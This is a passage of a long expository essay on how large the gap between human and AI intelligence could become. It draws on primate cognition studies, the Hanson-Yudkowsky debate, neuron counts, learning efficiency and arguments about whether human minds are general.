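| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
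| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Physical average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (understanding what others see and intend) | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **Social average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Chimpanzees and children had equal averages on the physical tasks, but each group did better on some of them. Seventy-four per cent of the chimpanzees used a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, against 23 per cent of the children. Chimpanzees were also better at following rewards that changed places (70 per cent against 57) and slightly better at adding quantities. Children were better at inferring hidden causes, for instance at finding a reward from the noise it made (85 per cent against 61).

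Social learning, meaning copying others, accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the average social score. It was tested in only three trials, but the average gives each of its three scales equal weight. In one task described by Scientific American, children got food out of a tube by copying the experimenter, while the apes bit, scratched and pummelled the tube. All three species did about equally well when they had to point at a cup to get a reward.

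These results fit the cultural account, but they don't establish that humans lack an advantage in general intelligence. The experiment compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Human adults are far better than toddlers at physical reasoning, and the experiment can't show how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from brain growth. Also, 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones allowed participants to succeed by guessing, which makes real differences in physical reasoning harder to see.

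Herrmann and colleagues themselves note that the children led on most of the causal tasks as well as the social ones, so the human speciality may instead be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. That ability would be useful well beyond culture.

In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) later gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If these tests barely separate apes from monkeys or ravens, they may also miss differences between apes and children, which is a further reason for caution.

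The gap in understanding other minds may be smaller than the 2007 scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked in anticipation at where someone wrongly thought an object was. The difference in copying, 86 per cent against 10, is much closer to Vinding's step from none to some.

### Whether the capacity for culture is itself design

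Even if all of this evidence is right, the human advantage can still be credited to design, because children's skill at learning from others is largely inborn. Herrmann and colleagues call it an evolved skill of the species, and the children in their study had it years before they started school. The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with people but did not become good imitators. The capacity for culture therefore counts as architecture, if architecture means whatever an individual does not acquire during its lifetime.

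Culture may in turn improve the design. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where conditions were similar for both, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that frequent chances to learn from others led natural selection to favour greater individual ability. But two species can differ for many reasons, so a single comparison is only suggestive.

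The best reply accepts that the capacity for culture comes from the brain's design and looks at what has happened since humans acquired it. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old and farming is about 12,000 years old, so the species had no agriculture, let alone science, for at least 94 per cent of its history. Vinding thinks that early humans had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics and science as people today but had nobody to teach them. If so, almost all of the difference in power between a band of hunter-gatherers and an industrial society comes from what people have learned. Hanson told AI Impacts that several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear change of architecture, were enough to make language and culture possible.

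The objection and the reply are compatible, because design and learning depend on each other. In the model above, r depends largely on design, but it has no effect on a species with no discoveries to pass on, so no fixed percentage of S comes from r. The human case shows that a small change in design can lead to a huge difference in ability, as Yudkowsky claims, and that the difference may consist almost entirely of accumulated knowledge, as Hanson claims.

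### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

Another way to compare the two views is to look at how AI has developed since the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. In 2023 a contributor to an online forum went through the debate, including its continuation up to 2013, and scored the predictions that could be checked by then. Five of them seemed fairly clear.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
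|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI programs come before emulations (computer copies of scanned brains)? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, though both men were very uncertain |
| Would it be easy to transfer what one AI has learned to another? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI carry over to others? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than the amount of computing? | Yes | No | Hanson |

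The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall, and gave particular weight to computing. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But from 2012 onwards, most progress relied on ever more computing. This counts against Yudkowsky, but it supports the importance of scale at least as much as the importance of content.

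Readers disputed some of the verdicts. One objected to the verdict on the transfer of learning, saying that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Engineers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, but usually only if the networks started from the same point and shared their early training.

The reviewer left open how much human knowledge AI would need. In 2017, Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero as support for his view, because it learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that make quick progress without much content. Language models seem to be evidence for Hanson's view, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing. One commenter thought Hanson was entirely right on this point, since the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people.

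Another commenter replied that this misread Hanson, who had praised Cyc because he expected people to assemble intelligence from many specialised parts. On this reading, Hanson should have been surprised that one general training method could produce so many different skills. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 generalised more, with a simpler architecture, than even he had argued for, though the reviewer found no clear prediction of this in the debate.

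Hanson seems right that capable systems need a vast amount of knowledge, but wrong about how they would get it. Developers didn't have to build separate modules for law, chemistry or French, because one general method for learning from text covered all three. That method comes fairly close to the master trick for learning that Yudkowsky thought possible, although it works only with a great deal of computing and data.

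Small improvements can also add up faster than Hanson expected. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task while a person supervises. A century now looks much too long, even though the figures are Anthropic's own and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

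Hanson has kept to his main conclusion since chatbots arrived. In a restatement quoted in the online discussion *While I've written on this many times before*, he argues that large parts of the world grew together in earlier economic transitions, and that the next one should take roughly a decade. His claim is about how evenly and quickly AI will advance, and the gap between AI and people could still become very large if he is right.

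### Why a learned gap need not be small

The same facts about culture suggest that a gap consisting mostly of knowledge may not stay small, even though people can learn too. A human child starts with none of its society's knowledge, and a contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* estimates that becoming an expert takes 20 to 30 years. An AI developer can start from much of what humanity has written down, and once one system has a skill, the developer can copy it without loss. In the model of cultural growth, such copying brings r close to 1.

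Human knowledge is also divided among many people. A result in one field may go unused for years before anyone in another field sees its relevance, while a single system with expert knowledge of both might see it immediately. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, argues that AI developers have little economic reason to divide knowledge among specialised systems, because it is usually more profitable to put as much data and computing as possible into one large model. If that continues, knowledge will be much less divided among AI systems than it is among people.

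There are two reasons for doubt. First, another contributor to the discussion of chimpanzees points out, as Vinding does, that accumulating knowledge better than humans may matter much less than accumulating it at all. Second, AI has so far drawn on knowledge that people built up. Someone with today's code and computers in 1950 might not have got very far with a language model, because there was no internet to train it on. Once a system has absorbed what people already know, its lead depends on how quickly it can add new knowledge, and whether its human training data holds it back is a separate question.

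The number of copies could make those additions very fast. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time, as Raj recounts. A week has 168 hours, so together they work

30,000 × 168 = 5,040,000 hours a week.

It would take 126,000 people working 40 hours each to supply the same number of hours. If the agents recorded what they found and the company trained its next model on the records, every copy of that model could start with the lessons of all 5 million hours, whereas no human organisation can pool its members' experience so completely.

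But hours worked don't measure ability, because an agent may get more done in an hour than a person, or it may spend the hour on an approach that an expert would have rejected immediately. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so 30,000 of them probably try fewer different ideas than 30,000 people would.

Even output is a poor measure of the gain. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he infers from standard economic models that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He says some of his colleagues disagree.

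The parts of a job that AI can't speed up then limit how fast the whole job gets done. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to limit progress too. If people have to do a tenth of a project themselves at their usual speed, the whole project can't be finished more than ten times as fast, however many agents work on the rest.

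## The case that size and training make most of the difference

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about content and architecture, though Hanson expected future minds to owe their abilities to computing power as well as content. A third view is that brains share one general way of learning, and that a mind's ability depends mainly on its size and how much experience it gets. If so, humans could have surpassed other animals, and an AI could surpass humans, without any special design.

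### One general learning design

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) proposes that people learn almost all their mental skills. He contrasts this with an older view, evolved modularity, which holds that natural selection built many specialised circuits into the brain, for tasks such as recognising faces or avoiding predators, and that learning mainly adjusts them. In his account, a newborn brain has only a rough layout, a few simple circuits, a reward system and a general learning algorithm. Formally, his universal learning machine has a prior (its initial assumptions about which models of the world are likely), a utility function (what it counts as good) and an algorithm that keeps rewriting the machine's internal program based on what it observes.

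His best evidence comes from cases where part of the brain takes on unfamiliar work. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Thaler and colleagues later found that blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise handle vision.

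Cannell adds that the genome can't specify every connection in a large brain. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. That leaves one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses, even if the genome described nothing else. Evolution must therefore build large brains by repeating simple modules and leaving the details to learning.

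The first reader to reply to Cannell objected that brain regions specialise in much the same places in nearly everyone, that damage to one region can destroy a single ability such as recognising faces, and that many mammals can do complex things straight after birth. Cannell answered that damage to a region also destroys whatever that region has learned, and that small, short-lived animals rely more on inborn circuits because they have less time to learn. His answer is reasonable, and the rewiring experiments are strong evidence against fixed circuitry in the cortex, but they are less informative about how much the initial layout helps. Cannell thinks crude surgery may explain why the ferrets saw less well, but the auditory cortex may also have been less suited to vision from the start.

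Cannell also argues that evolution repeatedly arrived at the same overall brain design, and that this leaves little room to improve on it. He regards the human brain as a primate brain scaled up about four times, and expects most further gains to come from scale too. The 2026 review *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* partly supports him. Vertebrate brains share a common plan, and almost all the structures and cell types found in mice also exist in primates. But the differences between species are large enough to cause problems when researchers apply results from mice to people.

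A shared plan is also weak evidence that the plan can't be improved. All vertebrates have a blind spot in each eye because their optic nerve passes through the retina. Octopuses, whose eyes evolved separately, have no blind spot. Evolution kept the vertebrate arrangement for hundreds of millions of years even though it isn't the best one possible, and the same could be true of how brains learn.

### Capacity as the human difference

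Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) give a psychological version of the argument in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory and attention, in a given time. They think a genetic increase in this capacity alone is enough to explain what sets humans apart.

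Cantlon and Piantadosi reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit human intelligence to a single special ability such as grammar or understanding other minds. Each theory explains only its own field. A special gift for grammar, for example, would not explain why people are also good with tools. Other animals also have some success with nearly every ability that researchers have proposed as uniquely human. And people do better than other animals even on simple tasks with arbitrary objects, where no such gift should help. The table shows some of the comparisons they collect.

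| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd object out of three, to 90% accuracy | 203 trials (ages 3 to 5), 96 trials (age 6) | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508 |
| Learning to tell sequences apart, to 90% accuracy | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
| Learning to remember pictures | More than 2,500 in five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years |

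On the first task, chimpanzees needed 11 to 23 times as many trials as the children, although a human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Some of the human lead probably comes from language and teaching, as Cantlon and Piantadosi accept, so the figures do not measure inborn capacity alone.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. Someone who can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB in mind sees ABA and cannot tell that AB repeats. They used a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. For "abbabbabb", that might be "repeat abb three times". A sequence has a pattern worth learning only if the program is shorter than the sequence. With fewer than four or five items there is generally no shorter program, so even a perfect learner can only memorise. An analogy such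 as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also relates four things. A small increase in memory, from three items to four or five, could therefore make a whole class of ideas learnable.

The bonobo Kanzi fits this account. He could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", so he understood that word order matters. He had trouble with "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", where the grammar isn't obviously harder but there are more things to keep in mind.

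Herrmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees matched young children on physical tasks, which seems to contradict a general human advantage. But those children were only two and a half, and Cantlon and Piantadosi think that children become able to handle relations among four items between the ages of three and five. They also attribute the children's huge lead in copying to capacity, because someone who learns by watching must keep up with the demonstrator. This explanation is less convincing, because if the toddlers already had much more capacity, they should have been ahead on the physical tasks as well.

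Cantlon and Piantadosi apply their theory only to differences between species, not to differences between people. They also acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, partly because it varies with the kind of information, and that researchers have not yet tested whether it causes the abilities in question. Without a separate measure, researchers could reason in a circle by inferring greater capacity from better performance and then using it to explain that performance. The number of neurons in a brain is the most obvious candidate for such a measure.

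### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei and counting them in small samples of the liquid. The table gives figures in billions.

| Species | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16.3 |
| Gorilla (estimates) | 33 | 9 |
| Chimpanzee (estimates) | 28 | 8 |
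| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Northern minke whale | 57.5 | 3.2 |

The whole-brain estimates for apes come from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the whale figures come from Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The rest come from Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), *The elephant brain in numbers*. The elephant and whale counts are each based on one animal.

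Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain, but only about twice as many in the cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. This fits the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, although the way neurons connect could have changed without affecting mass or proportions.

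Elephants show that the total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. They have three times as many neurons as people, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect may serve the trunk. Ranking species by the number of neurons in the cortex gives a more plausible order, with humans first, great apes second and elephants third. However, Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together predict ability best. Elephants do not fit that proposal, so the hypothesis now relies on the cortex alone.

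Whales may not fit even the narrower version. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, studied ten pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. They concluded that the number of neurons does not explain why humans are more intelligent. They used stereology, which involves counting cells under a microscope in small tissue samples and scaling up. They counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million.

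Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, think such counts are far too high. An earlier stereological study estimated that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons, four times their own figure, and they predict only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. Their method has the advantage of processing a whole half of the brain. But they counted only one minke whale, and Herculano-Houzel has for years defended a hypothesis that higher counts would undermine. Counting neurons in pilot whales by both methods would be a better test.

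Even if the whales turn out to have few cortical neurons, the threefold ratio between humans and chimpanzees can't show that size caused the difference in ability. Language and cumulative culture also arose in the human lineage, and comparing only two species can't separate their effects from those of a larger brain. The ratio does make it harder to argue that a huge difference in ability requires a huge difference in hardware.

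Differences among people suggest that the number of neurons alone does not determine ability. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review from 2024, compares three studies of the human cortex, and in each one some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. In one study, the counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and the lowest is below the estimate for chimpanzees. Some of this variation may be counting error. But if it is even partly real, the neuron counts of some people differ by nearly as large a factor as those of humans and chimpanzees, and nobody sees a comparable difference in what those people can do. Extra neurons probably help only with the right connections and something to learn.

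### Learning from far fewer words

The main evidence against the scale view is that people need far less material than language models do. Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day. By the age of 18 she has heard

20,000 × 365 × 18 ≈ 131 million words.

The three-trillion-token training collections that Genewein and colleagues describe contain about 17,000 times as many. If she heard 50,000 words a day, the factor would still be almost 7,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text. But a difference this large suggests that the brain has a better way of learning, better inborn assumptions, or both. The reader who objected to Cannell made the same point in 2015, when translation programs needed millions of sentence pairs and still translated worse than people.

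In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. One is that children also take in an enormous amount through their eyes and ears. Branwen replies that most of this input is repetitive, and that people who are deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability. Another is that children choose what to learn, but they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. A third is that the brain has a better learning rule. Researchers have proposed many rules that a brain could plausibly use, but none clearly beats backpropagation, the method that adjusts the weights of artificial networks.

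Branwen also points out that networks do not look like poor learners in closer comparisons. Once trained, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples, and researchers have had some success training models on only as much language as a child hears. It is therefore unclear why models need so much data to become generally capable, when they seem to learn from individual examples about as well as people do.

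Larger networks learn more from each example than smaller ones, and the brain's 100 trillion synapses are about 570 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. If one synapse does roughly the work of one parameter, which is very uncertain, some of the human advantage in learning from each example could come from scale. That advantage, which is otherwise evidence against the scale view, would then partly support it.

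Branwen builds a speculative proposal on this idea, starting from "grokking", an effect seen in small networks that learn arithmetic. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes begins to solve the new ones too, apparently because it has found a simpler general method. Branwen suggests training a network of 10 trillion to more than 100 trillion parameters on a small, varied set of data, in unusually large steps that would "catapult" it out of solutions based on memory. The resulting network might remember less than today's models but generalise more like people do. He rates the idea "unlikely". If it worked, the human advantage would come from both size and a different training procedure, which is part of the learning algorithm and therefore of the design.

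Developers have produced fluent language models that learn less efficiently than humans, so scale can substitute for better design where there is enough data. But if doctors have recorded only forty cases of a disease, developers can't buy a million more, and a mind that learns a lot from each case has the advantage. The human brain also proves that far more efficient learning is possible. If developers could combine that efficiency with the computing they already have, AI could improve a great deal without any increase in scale, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

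### A gap that follows resources

Cannell thought that progress up to 2015 supported Hanson's emphasis on content and computing, and predicted that human-level AI could arrive around when artificial networks matched the brain's computing power. At the time, one graphics processor could run a network with 10 billion synapses, so a network with 100 trillion would have needed about 10,000 processors. But no one knows how many parameters correspond to one synapse, and Branwen is puzzled that a network as small as GPT-3 can do so much.

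The scale view predicts that the gap will widen, but is less clear about when. Writing and computers extend what people can keep track of, as Cantlon and Piantadosi note, but only AI developers can increase the scale of the mind itself. The gap should therefore widen as their resources grow, and developers with similar resources should get similar results. A small team with a brilliant design but little hardware should not get far ahead, though on Yudkowsky's view it might. Giving people everything an AI has learned should not close the gap, because they lack the capacity to take it in.

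There is no mathematical reason to expect extra capacity to eventually become useless. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with sufficiently more memory, relative to the size of their input, can solve problems that computers with less cannot. The theorem does not establish whether those problems matter to anyone, or how much the next useful increase would cost. If the scale view is right, how large the gap can become depends on how much more computing power developers can obtain and how much ability each increase adds.

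## The case that human minds are already general

More computing power could make an AI faster and more knowledgeable without giving it a kind of understanding that people lack. According to one view, humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and there is no higher one. Minds past this point can differ enormously in speed, memory and how many things they can think about at once, but each can eventually learn whatever the others can.

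The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of this view. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning roughly that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood.

Number systems show what such a threshold might look like. If every number has its own symbol, a writer soon runs out of symbols. Ten digits whose value depends on their place can express any whole number. Later notations may be shorter or easier to use, but they can't express any more whole numbers. Even so, the digits can't express one third exactly without an addition such as a fraction bar. A system is therefore universal only over some range, and the range in Deutsch's claim is everything that has an explanation.

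Supporters of the view also point out that human civilisation builds aeroplanes, launches rockets and sends messages across oceans, while chimpanzees would never do any of this, however long they had. Supporters know of nothing as useful as these achievements that an AI could do but human civilisation could not do in the lifetime of the universe.

The lack of a clear example of a task that is forever beyond humans is weak evidence that human minds are general, because people may be unable to recognise what they are missing. One reply is that people can describe many problems they can't solve, so they should be able to describe a task they could never do. But they may already have done so without knowing it, because an open problem in mathematics that is permanently out of human reach could look just like one that somebody will solve next year.

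### From universal computation to universal explanation

The theory of computation offers a better argument. In the 1930s, mathematicians looked for an exact definition of what a clerk could calculate with pen and paper by following rules, without any insight. Alan Turing proposed an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that the clerk and the machine can compute the same functions. Nobody can prove it, because "what a clerk could do" is an informal idea, and Turing himself placed the thesis "between a theorem and a definition".

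*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains how physicists extend the thesis from clerks to the whole physical world, citing a 1985 paper by Deutsch. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics underlies every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although the simulation may take exponentially longer. With enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can therefore compute whatever any physical process computes. A Turing machine could compute anything computed even in Fox's extreme example, where someone encodes a message in entangled particles, throws them into a black hole and later decodes the radiation that comes out.

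An AI is also a physical system, so a clerk with unlimited time and paper could compute everything it computes. Some problems are impossible for both, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Fox notes that predictions about what no machine will ever do have often been wrong, but he still predicts that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute what a Turing machine cannot. He thinks an intelligent machine can at most make a computation more efficient, as quantum computers do when they factor large numbers.

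Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers needs a further step, because a person can follow rules without understanding anything. Someone who worked through a chess program's calculations by hand would arrive at an excellent move but might have no idea why it was good. The claim therefore also requires that understanding is itself a computation, and that a human brain can run the right computation directly rather than just follow its steps by rote.

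The first addition is plausible if the brain is a physical system. The second doesn't follow from the theory of computation, which sets a very low standard for universality. Very simple devices can run any program with enough memory, and the brain of a chimpanzee, or even an ant, might also qualify. If that were enough for universal explanation, the threshold would not separate humans from chimpanzees. Supporters can reply that universality depends on the learning program a brain runs, and that only humans have the right one. They may be correct, but that claim needs evidence about human learning, which the Church-Turing thesis doesn't provide.

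Differences among people make it harder to say where the threshold for generality lies. Most adults never learn quantum physics. If some of them could not learn it even with unlimited time and the best teachers, either the threshold falls within the human range or generality comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, a mind could be more general than any human's. Supporters think almost anyone could learn the subject eventually, but nobody can test this because nobody has unlimited time.

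### General or specialised

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts his dispute over this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. LeCun's main example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't explore moves quickly enough or remember enough of them.

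Hassabis called this "just plain incorrect" and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so its architecture can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

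LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. They also argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play far better are not hard to write.

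Hassabis and LeCun agree more than their language suggests, since both accept that real brains have limits and must specialise. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn without those limits, while LeCun describes what it can learn with them. The size of the capability gap depends on performance under real limits, so LeCun's description is more useful here, although it doesn't refute Hassabis's claim about the brain in principle.

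Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, each opening pair begins one that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1, so every way of guessing is right half the time on average. A method can do better only if some sequences are more common than others.

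The theorem gives AI no advantage over people, because it applies to machines too. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, and recommend that developers build specialised systems that learn new tasks quickly. The theorem also has little to do with the problems that people or machines face. The laws of physics make some patterns far more common than others, so a mind could be good at every problem that matters in this universe and still be average over all conceivable problems.

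### What "can learn" means

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, sets out a more direct test. An agent is general, by his definition, only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. A single task that some machine can learn and no human can would then prove that humans are not general. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists several candidates that narrow AI programs could already handle:

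- estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice or their DNA
- recovering a password from the sound of typing
- predicting a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina.

He says that people without computers can't do these things to any degree and are unlikely to be able to learn them.

He takes another example from LeCun, who imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its roughly one million fibres in random order. The child's brain would receive the same signals, but neighbouring fibres would no longer carry neighbouring points of the image. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this, but his prediction seems likely. The ferrets that learned to see with their auditory cortex don't contradict it, because their nerve fibres did not arrive in random order.

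Yampolskiy suggests a practical way to identify tasks that people can't learn, which is to estimate how fast an average person learns the task and check whether 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan, would be enough. If it wouldn't, and a computer can learn the task in seconds, then by this test humans are not general. Deutsch's supporters would not accept the test, because they regard lifespan and speed as differences of degree. Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "can learn", which Yampolskiy takes to mean within a lifetime and Deutsch's supporters take to mean given any amount of time.

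His further conclusions are weaker. He argues that the no free lunch theorem wouldn't apply to an AI able to choose among many algorithms, but the rule for choosing and the algorithms it chooses from together form a single algorithm, to which the theorem does apply. He also defines AGI as the ability to learn anything learnable, which makes it the same thing as superintelligence, and infers that AI will go from one to the other immediately. Under that definition it would, but we can't learn from a definition how long developers will take to get from a system with average human abilities to one that can learn everything learnable.

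Even if humans are not general, AI systems may not be able to do everything that humans can. Yampolskiy notes that people can't learn animal "languages" and animals can't learn chess, so the abilities of different species overlap, but neither species can do everything the other can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have a similar mix of abilities, which they call "strange intelligence". It would be superhuman in some areas, below human level in others, and liable to mistakes that few people would make.

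In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how difficult the generalisation was. By this measure, if two players start with the same built-in knowledge of chess and reach the same standard, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million, the first is more intelligent.

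Efficiency can have a maximum, unlike speed or memory. Suppose someone must identify a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Nine questions can distinguish only 2^9 = 512 possibilities, so no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten. A child who halves the range each time will never need more than ten. A superintelligence could not guarantee to do better, though it could play millions of games in the time the child took to play one.

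Few real tasks have such a simple optimum, and the definition doesn't tell us how close people come to it. In the same 2019 work, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Chollet described human intelligence as general only in a limited sense and saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. He pointed out that people have great difficulty with four or more dimensions. They are quite good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer algorithms at finding the longest route. These failures suggest that people learn efficiently mainly where evolution prepared them to.

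### One word by hand

Suppose that a person tries to match a language model by doing its calculations with pencil and paper. To produce each token, GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters. If she takes a minute for the two together and works eight hours every day, she has 175,200 working minutes a year. One token would take her

175,000,000,000 / 175,200 ≈ 1 million years.

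A token is about three quarters of a word, so each word of the answer would take her about 1.3 million years. Before starting the answer, she would have to work through the user's question, which takes another million years per token. She would also need 350 million pages to write down the model, at 500 parameters to a page.

Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, and some newer systems use only part of their parameters for each token. If a system used a tenth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, one clerk would still need about 130,000 years to produce a word. A million clerks who divided the work on GPT-3 perfectly could produce a word in about 16 months.

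LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve leads to a similar result. Someone who recorded the signals could in principle work out the original order of the fibres, because fibres that carry neighbouring points of an image tend to be active together. A million fibres form about 500 billion pairs. A person who took a minute to compare each pair, working eight hours a day, would need almost 3 million years, but a computer that compared a billion pairs a second would finish in just over eight minutes. Knowing the order would still not enable the person to see with the scrambled nerve.

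So even if people can in principle compute anything an AI can, the gap in practice could be any size. But the calculation weakens Deutsch's argument less than it weakens arguments that rely on universal computation alone. Students learn calculus in months from ideas that fit into a textbook, while simulating Isaac Newton's neurons would take them millions of years. If everything worth understanding has an explanation of manageable length, people can skip nearly all of the computation that went into finding that explanation.

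### Ideas with too many parts

Some explanations may be too long for human working memory. In the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell points out that someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still only think about how a few of them are related at a time. If a pattern appears only when all 500 are considered together, the person will not find it by using the notebook. A mind with a large enough advantage in working memory would then be able to understand things that a person could not.

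Such patterns exist. For example, a lamp could have 20 switches and be lit whenever an odd number of them are on. If every combination of switches is equally common, the lamp is lit half the time however any 19 of them are set, so someone who studies only those 19 will find no connection with the lamp.

The same example shows how people get around the limit. Once someone thinks of odd and even numbers, she can go through the switches one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd. The idea turns a pattern with 20 parts into 20 easy steps. Mathematical concepts such as "derivative" and "group" serve the same purpose.

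This works only if the pattern can be broken into parts. Twenty switches have 2^20, or about a million, combinations. If the lamp's response to each one were random, no rule would be shorter than the full table. A machine with more memory could store the table, but there would be nothing more to understand. Between these two extremes, there could be rules much shorter than the table that still have thousands of inseparable parts. A person could check any part of such a rule and still never grasp the whole, while an AI might be able to use it as a single idea.

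Towell thinks protein folding is such a case. Thousands of units in a protein chain can affect one another, and the chain's final shape depends on all of them together. People tried for decades to predict these shapes with supercomputers before the program AlphaFold succeeded. Towell concludes that AlphaFold reasons at a depth no human mind can reach.

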